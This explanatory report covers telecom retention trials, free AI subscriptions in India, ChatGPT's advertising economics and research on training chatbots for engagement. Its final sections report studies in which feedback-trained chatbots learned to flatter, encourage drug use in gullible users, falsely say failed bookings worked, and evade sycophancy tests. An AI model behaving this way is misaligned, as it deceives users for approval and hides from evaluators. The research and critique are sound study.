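Ebbes and colleagues then estimated what the operator would have earned if it had sent an offer only when their model predicted that the offer would raise spending. For this estimate they used draws that they had kept out of the model, one for each of about 462,000 customers.

The policy would have raised average recharges by 1.1%, or about $1 per customer for each draw, while sending offers to 49% of qualifying customers instead of 80%. The researchers also simulated sending the same smaller number of offers to customers picked at random, and recharges were still 0.2% higher than under the operator's actual policy. If the operator could drop more than a third of its offers at random without losing revenue, the average offer was not bringing in extra money.

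The gains varied a good deal:

- For campaigns aimed at dormant customers, the new policy raised recharges by 3.9%.
- For the third of campaigns with the largest no-offer groups, the gain was 10.8%. The model had more to learn from in these cases, because it could see more often what people did without an offer.
- For the third of campaigns with the smallest no-offer groups, recharges fell by 2.6%.
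- For campaigns that gave credit or a bonus, recharges fell by 1.6%.

The last of these is the most relevant to recharge bonuses, and its result is discouraging for targeting. However, the researchers had no data on the size of the rewards, so the operator might still have benefited overall by giving away less credit.

To reduce churn, an operator would usually start with the customers most likely to leave, as in the forecasting model of Mismar and colleagues. Ascarza had already challenged this approach in 2018, using field data from a wireless provider. According to the American Marketing Association's *Escarza's Retention Futility* (2019), she argued that companies should choose customers by how much an offer is likely to change their behaviour. An offer is wasted on a customer who is almost certain to leave whatever the operator does.

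### A recommendation that raised churn

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a test in which a South American mobile operator tried to keep customers by moving them to cheaper plans. The campaign increased the share of customers who left.

*Target the ego or target the group*, by Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, describes this service as prepaid, which is only partly right. Customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month, received a bonus on top, and could buy more if they ran out. No contract bound them to stay. But the plan renewed automatically every month, whereas ordinary prepaid customers have to decide to pay again. The result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a standard prepaid account.

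The trial covered 64,147 customers who regularly spent much more than their plan's basic fee. The operator telephoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and recommended one of two larger plans. At least one of these plans would have cost the customer less in each of the previous three months. Anyone who switched within a month got an extra $15 of credit in each of the next three months. The other 10,058 got no call.

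Over the next three months, the operator lost 10.0% of the customers it had set out to call, compared with 6.4% of the others. Only 828 people accepted the offer, while the difference in churn implies that the campaign drove away about 1,900. Among customers who stayed, the calls made no difference to average spending.

The harm was among the 98% of the treatment group who did not accept the offer. Of these customers, 10.1% left, compared with 6.4% of the group that got no call. An analyst who looked only at the people who accepted could easily have missed this, because just 5.9% of them left. People who accept a new plan are presumably less likely to be thinking of leaving in the first place.

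Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the call prompted people to reconsider their plans. Many had stayed on an unsuitable plan because they never thought about it, and once the operator raised the subject, some may have looked at its rivals as well. Consistent with this, customers who turned down the offer were still more likely to change plans later than customers who got no call (8.2% against 6.5%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for past use. *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, an interview with Iyengar in the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, draws on his account to advise against reminding customers that they have options.

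The second explanation is that the call drew attention to past bills. It raised churn by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month and by 2.7 points among those with steadier spending. The increase was also larger among customers whose spending was already falling. Among customers with steady spending who exceeded their plan by the least, churn was 8.1% with the call and 8.8% without it, a difference too small to mean much.

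Customers may simply dislike being contacted by their phone company. The researchers checked this using another of the operator's campaigns, which texted contract customers an offer of a discounted handset if they signed up for 18 months. Among those who declined, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of customers who got no message, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because a text message is less intrusive than a phone call and these customers rarely left anyway.

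### Two months of free calls

*Unintended Consequences of Loyalty Initiatives* (Henderson, 2013) tested a gift with no conditions at a large telecom company whose customers paid monthly bills for home phone lines. The company gave some customers two months of free calls as a thank-you and told its staff not to try to sell them anything.

Nine months later, 7% of the customers who received the gift had left, compared with 6% of a comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with anything from a reduction in departures of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 3.

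The comparison was also not fully randomised. The company picked 2,000 customers at random to receive the gift, but its call centre reached only 1,132 of them. Henderson then selected 1,132 other customers who resembled them in age, spending and other recorded characteristics. People who answer calls from their phone company may still differ in unrecorded ways from those who don't.

Among customers who got no gift, those with very regular bills were less likely to leave, but this difference did not appear among customers who got the gift. Henderson thinks the gift interrupted their habit. Their bills dropped to zero for two months and then came back, which may have prompted them to ask what they were paying for. This interpretation is suggestive at best, because fewer than 140 customers left in total, but it fits the South American finding well.

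### When doing nothing means leaving

These results look less contradictory because an ordinary prepaid customer who does nothing drops out, while someone with automatic renewal or a monthly bill stays. Reminding the prepaid customer of the service and giving her some credit can only make her less likely to leave. For the others, an offer that makes them think about the service can disrupt their habit of paying for it.

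If this explanation is right, free chatbot users should respond to a well-timed offer more like the Australian customers, and paying subscribers more like the South American ones. Some subscribers may cancel when the company reminds them what they pay.

Godinho de Matos and colleagues ran a further trial with a company that sold television, internet and phone service to households, which had to commit to a minimum period when they signed up. For eight months, the company used a forecasting model to flag households that were likely to leave, then randomly chose which of them to list for a call offering a better deal. Being on the list reduced churn by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. Inertia should have helped this company keep customers too, yet its calls were still beneficial. One possible reason is that many of the flagged households were already comparing prices, so the calls had little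 inertia to disturb.

The company also put some of the households' friends on its call list. The researchers identified these friends from evening and weekend calls between landlines. Listing them cut churn among the likely leavers by another 1.3 points, but did not significantly affect whether the friends left. The Australian plan offered unlimited calls within the network, whereas the researchers say this service had no explicit advantage for households whose friends used it too. They suggest instead that people may have compared deals with their friends or followed their example.

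### Whether customers were better off

The operators in these trials recorded calls, payments and customer departures, which affect their revenue. None of the trials measured whether the offers were good for customers.

In Australia, a woman who topped up after getting free credit may have been glad to keep her number and hear from her friends more often, or she may have spent money she had meant to save. The records would look the same either way. They also cover only one network, so some of the extra calls may have replaced calls from another SIM or messages on WhatsApp. If so, the operator gained business, but the customer may not have used her phone more than before. The lasting rise in use is therefore not evidence that anyone became dependent on the service.

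Spending is also a poor measure of welfare. When heavy users in the Middle East recharged less after an offer, the operator lost revenue. An operator would count that campaign as a failure, but the customers presumably got the same service for less money.

The South American trial came closest to considering the customer's interest, because the researchers checked that the recommended plans would have saved people money. But they couldn't tell where customers went after leaving. If many of them found a cheaper plan with a rival, the campaign may have helped customers even though it failed for the operator. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask people in both groups how much they now spent on phone service in total and whether they were happy with their choice.

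## Free AI subscriptions on Indian phone plans, and what a returning user is worth

In 2025, Indian phone companies began to include AI subscriptions with calls and data. Under one of these schemes, a customer who stops recharging loses her chatbot subscription along with her phone service. The phone company hopes to keep her paying, and the chatbot company hopes she will get used to its product and eventually pay for it. *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (Bordoloi, 2025) attributes such giveaways to competition for a huge market with no strong chatbot of its own, rather than to philanthropy.

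### The three main offers

Airtel made the first of these offers in July 2025, when it offered a free year of Perplexity Pro to all 360 million of its customers in India, including those who had only home internet or satellite television. Perplexity is a search engine that answers questions in full sentences, and the Pro version allows more searches and a choice of AI models. Airtel (2025) valued the subscription at ₹17,000. Customers had to claim it in Airtel's app by 17 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Airtel Rolls Out Free One-Year Perplexity Pro to 360 Million Customers*, and Perplexity reached the top of India's App Store rankings after the launch.

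Airtel's rival Jio made a similar deal with Google. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), a press release from Jio's parent company, announced 18 free months of Google AI Pro, which includes higher limits on Google's chatbot Gemini, tools for making images and videos, and extra online storage. Reliance valued the 18 months at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. Jio offered the plan first to customers aged 18 to 25 and then to everyone on its unlimited 5G plans, as Sharma reported in *Jio Extends Free Google AI Pro to All 5G Users*. The offer was still open a year later, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Pratahkal (2026).

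OpenAI made its offer directly to users, who could claim 12 free months of ChatGPT Go in India from 4 November 2025. It had launched the plan there in August at ₹399 a month (then about $4.50). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4* reports OpenAI's statement that paid ChatGPT subscriptions in India more than doubled in the first month after Go's launch. By making Go free, OpenAI gave up money that some people were already paying, and it postponed most existing subscribers' next bill by a year.

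| Offer | Who could claim it | Free period | Usual price | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro with Airtel | All Airtel customers | 12 months | ₹17,000 a year | July 2026 |
| Google AI Pro with Jio | Adults on unlimited 5G plans of ₹349 or more | 18 months | ₹1,950 a month | April 2027 |
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India without a more expensive ChatGPT plan | 12 months | ₹399 a month | November 2026 |

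### A chatbot as a recharge bonus

Jio's offer is the closest to a top-up reward. Jio's *Pro plan of Google Gemini* states that both prepaid and postpaid customers qualify, but that they must keep an eligible plan active for the whole 18 months to keep the benefit. If each ₹349 recharge lasts 28 days, a prepaid customer needs 20 of them, costing ₹6,980 in total. In return, she gets phone service and an AI subscription with a list price five times that total.

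The list price overstates what she gains, because few people who spend ₹349 a month on their phone would pay ₹1,950 for a chatbot. It also overstates what Google gives up, because Google's main extra cost is the computing and storage people use, and many who claim the plan will probably use little.

Jio can benefit because the offer gives customers on cheaper plans a reason to move up to ₹349 and customers already there a reason not to let their plan lapse. The second effect resembles Cell C's rule that a timely recharge saves an old bonus, but a Jio customer may lose a tool she uses every day, which is a bigger loss than the few rand of airtime a Cell C customer lost by recharging late. She may also have filled much of the plan's 5 terabytes of storage with photographs, which would give her a strong reason to keep paying regardless of how good the chatbot is.

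Jio also invites other operators' customers to buy a Jio SIM and claim the offer. Many people in India own two SIMs, so this could move a good deal of spending to Jio even if those customers keep their existing SIMs.

None of this is evidence that the offer has reduced churn. As in the phone trials, comparing customers who accepted it with those who didn't would be misleading. Jio's staggered launch allowed a better comparison, between 25-year-olds, who could claim the plan at once, and 26-year-olds, who had to wait, but the wait may have been too short to reveal much.

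Jio may have considered combining a recharge reward with an AI benefit. Undated home broadband terms that Jio posted on a test server give existing customers a free month after two monthly recharges of at least ₹699, and the same scheme includes a Gemini benefit. The terms may never have taken effect.

All of these are access incentives, since a Jio customer gets the same kind of plan that Google sells to others. If the phone offer brings more people to Gemini, Google could later try to keep them by changing the model, but the offer doesn't require it to.

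### When the free year ended

Jio customers lose their AI subscription if they do nothing, whereas the free year of ChatGPT Go becomes a paid subscription by default.

People had to supply a card or connect UPI, India's instant payment system, to enrol. Sharma (2025) explained in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Go Free for 12 Months in India Starts Today* that the subscription would renew every month at no charge for a year, after which OpenAI would bill the full price. Anyone who cancelled early would lose access at the end of that 30-day cycle and couldn't claim the offer again on the same account. A cautious user therefore couldn't cancel on the first day and keep the free year, but had to remember to cancel before it ended.

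The offer therefore moved people from something like a prepaid account to something like a contract. After the free year, OpenAI could collect ₹399 a month even from people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026. The day before, Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) told readers how to find their own end date and stop the charge. If reminders make subscribers reconsider, as they seem to have done in the South American phone trial, such coverage probably led some people to cancel.

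OpenAI seems to have used a discount to try to keep some subscribers in India. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reported that some subscribers who tried to cancel got an offer of ₹99 a month for three months, a 75% discount. OpenAI has not said whether this was a retention offer, a test or a regional promotion, or how it chose who got it. If it chose people at random, it could run the same sort of trial as the phone operators did. Making the offer at cancellation also makes sense, because someone who is cancelling has already noticed the price, so the offer can't do much harm by drawing attention to it.

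The discount may still have cost OpenAI money. Kanchwala's article repeats instructions for getting it: start to cancel, give price as the reason, and choose Gemini as the replacement for ChatGPT. Subscribers who would have paid ₹399 can follow these steps too. The instructions also make the survey less useful, since OpenAI can no longer tell who is really moving to Gemini and who just wants the ₹99 price.

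The number of people who went on to pay is still unknown. In November, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's business in India, said the country had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other and that their number had doubled since January. He said the challenge was to turn users into paying subscribers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that he did not give the current number of users or the number who pay. The last figure OpenAI had published was more than 100 million weekly users in February.

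Even a doubling in weekly users would be weak evidence about the free year, because that count includes everyone on the ordinary free plan and ChatGPT was growing worldwide. Perplexity's App Store ranking is no better, because it reflects interest when the Airtel offer began, not how many people stayed after their free year ended.

When conversion figures appear, the first month's will be the least informative because they will include people who paid by accident. A count of people still paying three or four months later would be much better.

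### A bonus with an expiry date

Some chatbot allowances work like bonus airtime. Under the terms of its *ChatGPT Atlas Default Browser Promotion*, OpenAI gave higher ChatGPT usage limits for up to seven days to people who made Atlas, its web browser, the default on their computer. The higher limits applied only inside Atlas and only while it remained the default. Cell C's free airtime had similar restrictions in 2014. It lasted three days and worked only on Cell C's own network.

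Cell C's bonus, however, required customers to pay again every few days, while the Atlas bonus required one decision that most people would probably never revisit. OpenAI didn't have to offer anything more after the week ended to keep its browser in place.

### What one more conversation earns

Whether a company gains from heavier use depends on how it charges. The profit from one extra minute or conversation is roughly as follows:

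- For pay-per-use airtime, it is the price minus the network cost.
- For a flat subscription, it is the added chance of renewal times the value of a renewal, minus the computing cost.
- For advertising, it is the ad income minus the computing cost.

The figures in this example are invented. A minute of calls sells for ₹1 and costs the operator ₹0.10. A chatbot conversation costs ₹1 to compute, and a subscriber who renews is worth ₹2,000 in later profit. One more conversation raises a light user's chance of renewing by 0.25 percentage points, but a heavy user's by only 0.005, because she is almost certain to renew anyway. On a plan with ads, each conversation has a 5% chance of producing a click that pays ₹30.

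| One extra unit of use | Added income | Added cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute of paid airtime | ₹1.00 | ₹0.10 | ₹0.90 |
| Conversation, light subscriber, no ads | ₹5.00 | ₹1.00 | ₹4.00 |
| Conversation, heavy subscriber, no ads | ₹0.10 | ₹1.00 | −₹0.90 |
| Conversation with ads, ignoring renewal | ₹1.50 | ₹1.00 | ₹0.50 |

An operator that charges by the minute makes money on every extra call. A subscription company gains a lot when a light user comes back, since she might otherwise cancel, but loses money each time a heavy user comes back. It therefore has a reason to encourage regular use, and then to limit that use once it becomes heavy.

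Advertising removes that limit. The next table uses the same invented costs to show the monthly profit from three users who have 20, 100 and 600 conversations a month.

| Conversations a month | ₹399 subscription, no ads | ₹399 subscription with ads | Free with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ₹379 | ₹409 | ₹10 |
| 100 | ₹299 | ₹449 | ₹50 |
| 600 | −₹201 | ₹699 | ₹300 |

Without ads, the heaviest of the three users is the least profitable, and the company would be better off if she left. Ads make her the most profitable. ChatGPT Go in India now belongs in the middle column because its subscribers pay a flat price and see ads.

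The reversal depends on ad income exceeding the computing cost. If ads earned ₹0.50 per conversation instead of ₹1.50, each extra conversation would lose ₹0.50, and the heaviest user would be the least profitable on every plan in the table. In either case, cheaper computing makes heavy use more attractive to the company. If computing cost ₹0.10 per conversation rather than ₹1, the company would no longer lose anything on the heavy subscriber's extra conversation, and its profit on a conversation with ads would rise from ₹0.50 to ₹1.40.

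Computing is a large expense for chatbot companies. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing at more than $9 billion. The computing figure probably includes the computing used to develop new models, so dividing it by the number of conversations wouldn't give the cost of each one.

A subscription company can also save money by setting tighter usage limits, giving shorter answers or sending some questions to a cheaper model. Users of a flat-price chatbot may therefore have as much reason to worry about skimping as about a product that tries to keep them talking.

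### What a free year has to bring in

The same invented figures show why a company might give away a year's subscription. A claimant who has 20 extra conversations a month costs ₹240 over the year. If a subscriber who stays on is worth ₹2,000, the offer breaks even when 12 in every 100 claimants become paying subscribers who otherwise wouldn't have:

extra payers needed = cost of the free year ÷ value of a payer = 240 ÷ 2,000 = 12%.

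The company also loses fees from any claimants who would have paid from the start. If 5 in 100 would have bought the plan at ₹399 a month for the whole year, the average cost per claimant rises by about ₹240, and the company needs about 24 extra payers per 100 claimants. A giveaway is therefore riskier for a plan that is already selling well, as Go was.

Advertising makes free subscriptions easier to justify because it brings in money from users who never pay. ChatGPT began showing ads in India in August 2026, more than two months before the first free one-year subscriptions ended.

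### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a last resort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and only adults on the Free and Go plans see them. OpenAI chooses each ad based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads.

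*ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reported that OpenAI's American pilot of ads in ChatGPT passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. That was about 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. By late August, OpenAI had launched ads in markets including Canada, Australia, Japan, Brazil and much of Europe. In India, it expected more than 50 brands to start advertising in the first week, and it planned to let businesses place their own ads from September, with daily budgets from ₹725.

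OpenAI lets free users refuse ads, but they then get fewer free messages a day (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). This fits the arithmetic above, because messages cost OpenAI money and ads help pay for them.

Where ads appear and how they are priced affect which conversations bring in money. OpenAI doesn't place ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics, so a long conversation about someone's depression uses computing power and earns no ad income directly. OpenAI has also started charging advertisers by the click, The Next Web reported, so a request for help choosing a pressure cooker is likely to be worth more than an evening of confiding in the chatbot.

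This weakens the simplest version of the worry, that a company with ads will want people to talk about their troubles for hours. But some incentive remains, because somebody who confides in ChatGPT at night may be more likely to open it the next day when she wants to buy something.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026). It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. It added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and said that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

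Critics doubted that the promise about time would last. Advisor Perspectives (2026) said OpenAI could probably keep its other promises in the short term but would find this one harder. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that once a company earns money from ads, it is hard not to optimise for more of them, and he hoped ads would remain a small part of OpenAI's business.

OpenAI had already replied in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published before it had any ads. It said that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time or clicks, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced break reminders for long sessions. In its view, its interests align with those of its users because people who get real help will keep subscribing.

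In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A company can keep a promise not to optimise for time and still optimise for return visits. Such a promise may not limit ad income much either, because ads appear below answers and time alone earns nothing. Someone who opens ChatGPT six times a day for two minutes could see more ads than someone who spends an hour working through one long document.

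OpenAI's argument that users return because the product is useful is convincing for some tasks. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work, the user finds out within a minute, so a company that wants her to return has to get the formula right. The argument is weaker for personal advice. A woman who has decided to miss her sister's wedding may not learn for years whether the chatbot was right to encourage her, and in the meantime she may return because it was pleasant to talk to. People who return valued something about the product, but it could have been either good help or flattery.

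Even if OpenAI keeps its promise that ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers, it could still earn more from a version that people open more often. To find out whether it rewards such versions, one would need to know which measures it uses to train models and choose between them. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not say what those measures were.

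### Flat revenue and personal agents

OpenAI now has more reason to care about income from each user. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's figures in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is too short to establish a trend. But its costs are still so high that its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue for that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

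A company in this position can raise prices, convert more free users to paid plans, show more ads or cut the cost of computing. Only some of these depend on people using the product more. Slow growth strengthens the motive to increase engagement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has acted on that motive.

OpenAI is also competing to provide personal agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. On 2 December it opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user has connected. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by late October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising, so it has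 long made money from frequent use.

Agents could make time spent a much less important measure. An agent that books a dentist's appointment while its user is asleep is useful without holding her attention. But under a flat subscription, agents also make heavy use more expensive for the provider, because they can keep using computing power when the user is away.

An agent company may most need to remain the one that users have connected to their email, calendar and shopping accounts. Users who switch to a rival have to connect those accounts again and teach the new agent their preferences. Many prepaid customers keep topping up a SIM mainly to keep their number, and people could similarly stay with an agent to avoid that work, whether or not it flatters them.

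## Training chatbots to lengthen conversations

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, provides the clearest published example of a company using its customers' behaviour to shape a chatbot's answers. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to raise retention, assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Their chatbot is long out of date, but few companies have explained so openly what they rewarded.

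### Labels from user behaviour

Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, and raters may struggle to say which of two replies is more engaging. Irvine and colleagues instead took their labels from things users had already done:

- Continuing. A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies in every conversation count as failures.
- Not retrying. Users can press a button to get a different reply. A reply counts as good unless the user pressed it.
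- Star ratings. The app asks users to rate 5% of replies, from one star to four.

Suppose a conversation has six replies, the user asks for a new version of the third, and K is 2. The continuing labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the retry labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. If a reply must pass both tests to get a 1, the combined labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.

The continuing label is crude. It marks the last two replies in a conversation as failures even if the user stopped because her bus arrived or because she got the advice she needed.

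Chai had 50 million partial conversations to label in this way. Irvine and colleagues used up to 24 million of them to train a reward model, a small language model that used the end of a conversation to estimate the chance that the latest reply would be labeled 1.

### Choosing one reply out of four

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model that Chai had trained further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it dull. For each message from a user, GPT-J generated four replies. The reward model scored them and the app sent the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N.

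In this invented example, a user has written that he quarrelled with his manager:

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "That sounds like a hard day." | 0.52 |
| "Maybe she had a point about the deadline." | 0.38 |
| "She sounds awful. What did she say to you?" | 0.71 |
| "You could talk to her again tomorrow." | 0.47 |

The app sends the third reply, which takes the user's side and ends with a question that invites an answer. The score doesn't separate the effects of these two features. A real reward model might score the reply highly only because of the question.

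Irvine and colleagues left GPT-J's weights alone (the weights are the numbers that determine what a model writes). Selection can still change what users read a great deal. If a quarter of GPT-J's replies flatter the user and the reward model always ranks those highest, the user gets a flattering reply whenever at least one of the four candidates flatters:

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68.

Flattery would rise from 25% of replies to 68% without any change to the chatbot. With 16 candidates it would reach 99%.

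### Longer conversations and more returns

Most of Chai's A/B tests ran for about 12 hours and compared the average length of conversations with and without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million continuing labels lengthened conversations by 51%, and one trained on the same number of retry labels lengthened them by 21%. Choosing from 16 candidates rather than four added another 14% but required far more computing. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

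A separate test followed new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 in each group. The changes below are relative to a group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retry model hardly lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention about twice as much as the continuing model. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. This result weakens the assumption that longer conversations are what bring people back. Many users may return because the chatbot annoys them less.

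The star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the most pleasing ones. A reward model that selected for replies with three or more stars lengthened conversations by 10%, while one that selected only for four-star replies lengthened them by about 1%, which is within the margin of error.

These are relative gains, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying retention rates. A 30% rise could mean that 13% of users remained after a month instead of 10%. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some results should be, and the gains of up to 70% in conversation length cited in its abstract don't appear in any of its tables.

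The tests by Irvine and colleagues are good evidence that a company can raise retention by choosing replies that keep people talking and satisfied. The tests don't establish that the replies became more flattering, or that flattery brought people back, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the selected replies flattered people. They also did not measure whether the replies were true, or whether users felt better or worse after a month.

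### Chai since 2023

Chai soon began to change the chatbot's weights as well. According to a timeline on Chai's website, in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, to make its chatbot less likely to write replies that end a session. That December, it increased the number of candidate replies from four to eight. It credits newer training methods with raising engagement by 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. In November 2025 it began training larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and it says that both rose by 25% after an upgrade the next month. Chai doesn't explain in the timeline how it measured these gains.

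Chai has also changed what it measures. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), its paper on mixing several models in one conversation, warns that retention may not match what a company wants to measure, and defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user.

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space that a 30-day retention test was "insanely slow" and that the company had cut the wait for feedback to about three hours, which lets it try many more models. But a three-hour test can't detect whether users who enjoy a conversation regret it a week later, so it favours models that please people immediately.

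The 2023 paper probably exaggerated the app's size. It refers to millions of daily users, but Chai's timeline shows 500,000 in October 2023 and over a million only in January 2025. The business has grown since then, and in a July 2026 press release, Chai (2026) reported revenue of $100 million a year and said its app was going through Apple's App Store review.

### Hearts and thumbs-ups at Meta

Meta has trained chatbots on its users' reactions, with safeguards that Chai's paper lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being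 active in the second week. This link may not be causal, because people who already like a chatbot probably give it more hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a reward weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They set the weight for hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the 0.3 version got 28% more.

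The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers, because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions with the heart reward, and helpfulness fell further in the 0.3 version. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to refusals, including justified ones.

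Another Meta team worked on the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) made engagement their explicit goal and went through 15 versions of the model. They released eight of these after launch and tested each for a week against the previous version. Seven raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them.

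The main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided not to use these predictions as direct rewards. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a chatbot rewarded for it could learn to flatter them. The team compared this with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew over flattery. The team still used both predictions to help pick example replies for training, where they influenced the model less directly.

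Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Users probably welcomed fewer lectures. But a model can sound less preachy by failing to object when it should, and the main characteristics the team tracked did not include agreement with users who are wrong.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

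*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when users reward harmful answers. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's answers, and they trained the chatbot to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst.

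Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Some asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of going.
- Some were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
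- Some asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

People who confide in a chatbot probably do not all want encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use among those users and to give everyone else proper advice.

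Even a small minority of users can affect what a chatbot learns, because it can treat them differently without losing approval from everyone else. If 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of good advice, a chatbot that always gives good advice earns approval 98% of the time, and one that always encourages earns it 2% of the time. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and respond accordingly earns approval every time.

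In the experiment, each user had a short background description. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the descriptions gave a different cue. Real users don't come with such descriptions, but their messages and the chatbot's stored memories of them could provide similar cues.

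Standard tests might not catch this. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model.

The users in this experiment were simulated, however, and the researchers wrote the rules under which harmful answers earned approval. They concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic, because users who followed the harmful advice had a good time and then rated the chatbot more highly. The experiment is good evidence that training will exploit such feedback where it exists, but it can't show how often real people give it.

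Williams and colleagues reply that a trial on real users would be costly and possibly unethical, and that only a few people need to respond in this way. Meta's work with hearts is a partial check because its users were real. Meta's chatbot learned to be cheerful and say affectionate goodbyes, which is far milder than encouraging drug use. But Meta also rewarded safety, and a rise in average reactions would reveal little about harm to one user in 50.

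### When training amplifies agreement

Evidence also suggests that raters like agreement, whether or not a company is trying to raise retention. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five chatbots. In a large set of human choices between answers, they also found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for whether it was true. Training chatbots to satisfy such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement, according to the summary of the study in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

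Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition for this to happen in an idealised version of preference training. Take a user who believes something false. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be the reply's score from the reward model, and let β be how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Training makes the chatbot agree more often if and only if

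E[exp(βr) | A = 1] > E[exp(βr) | A = 0].

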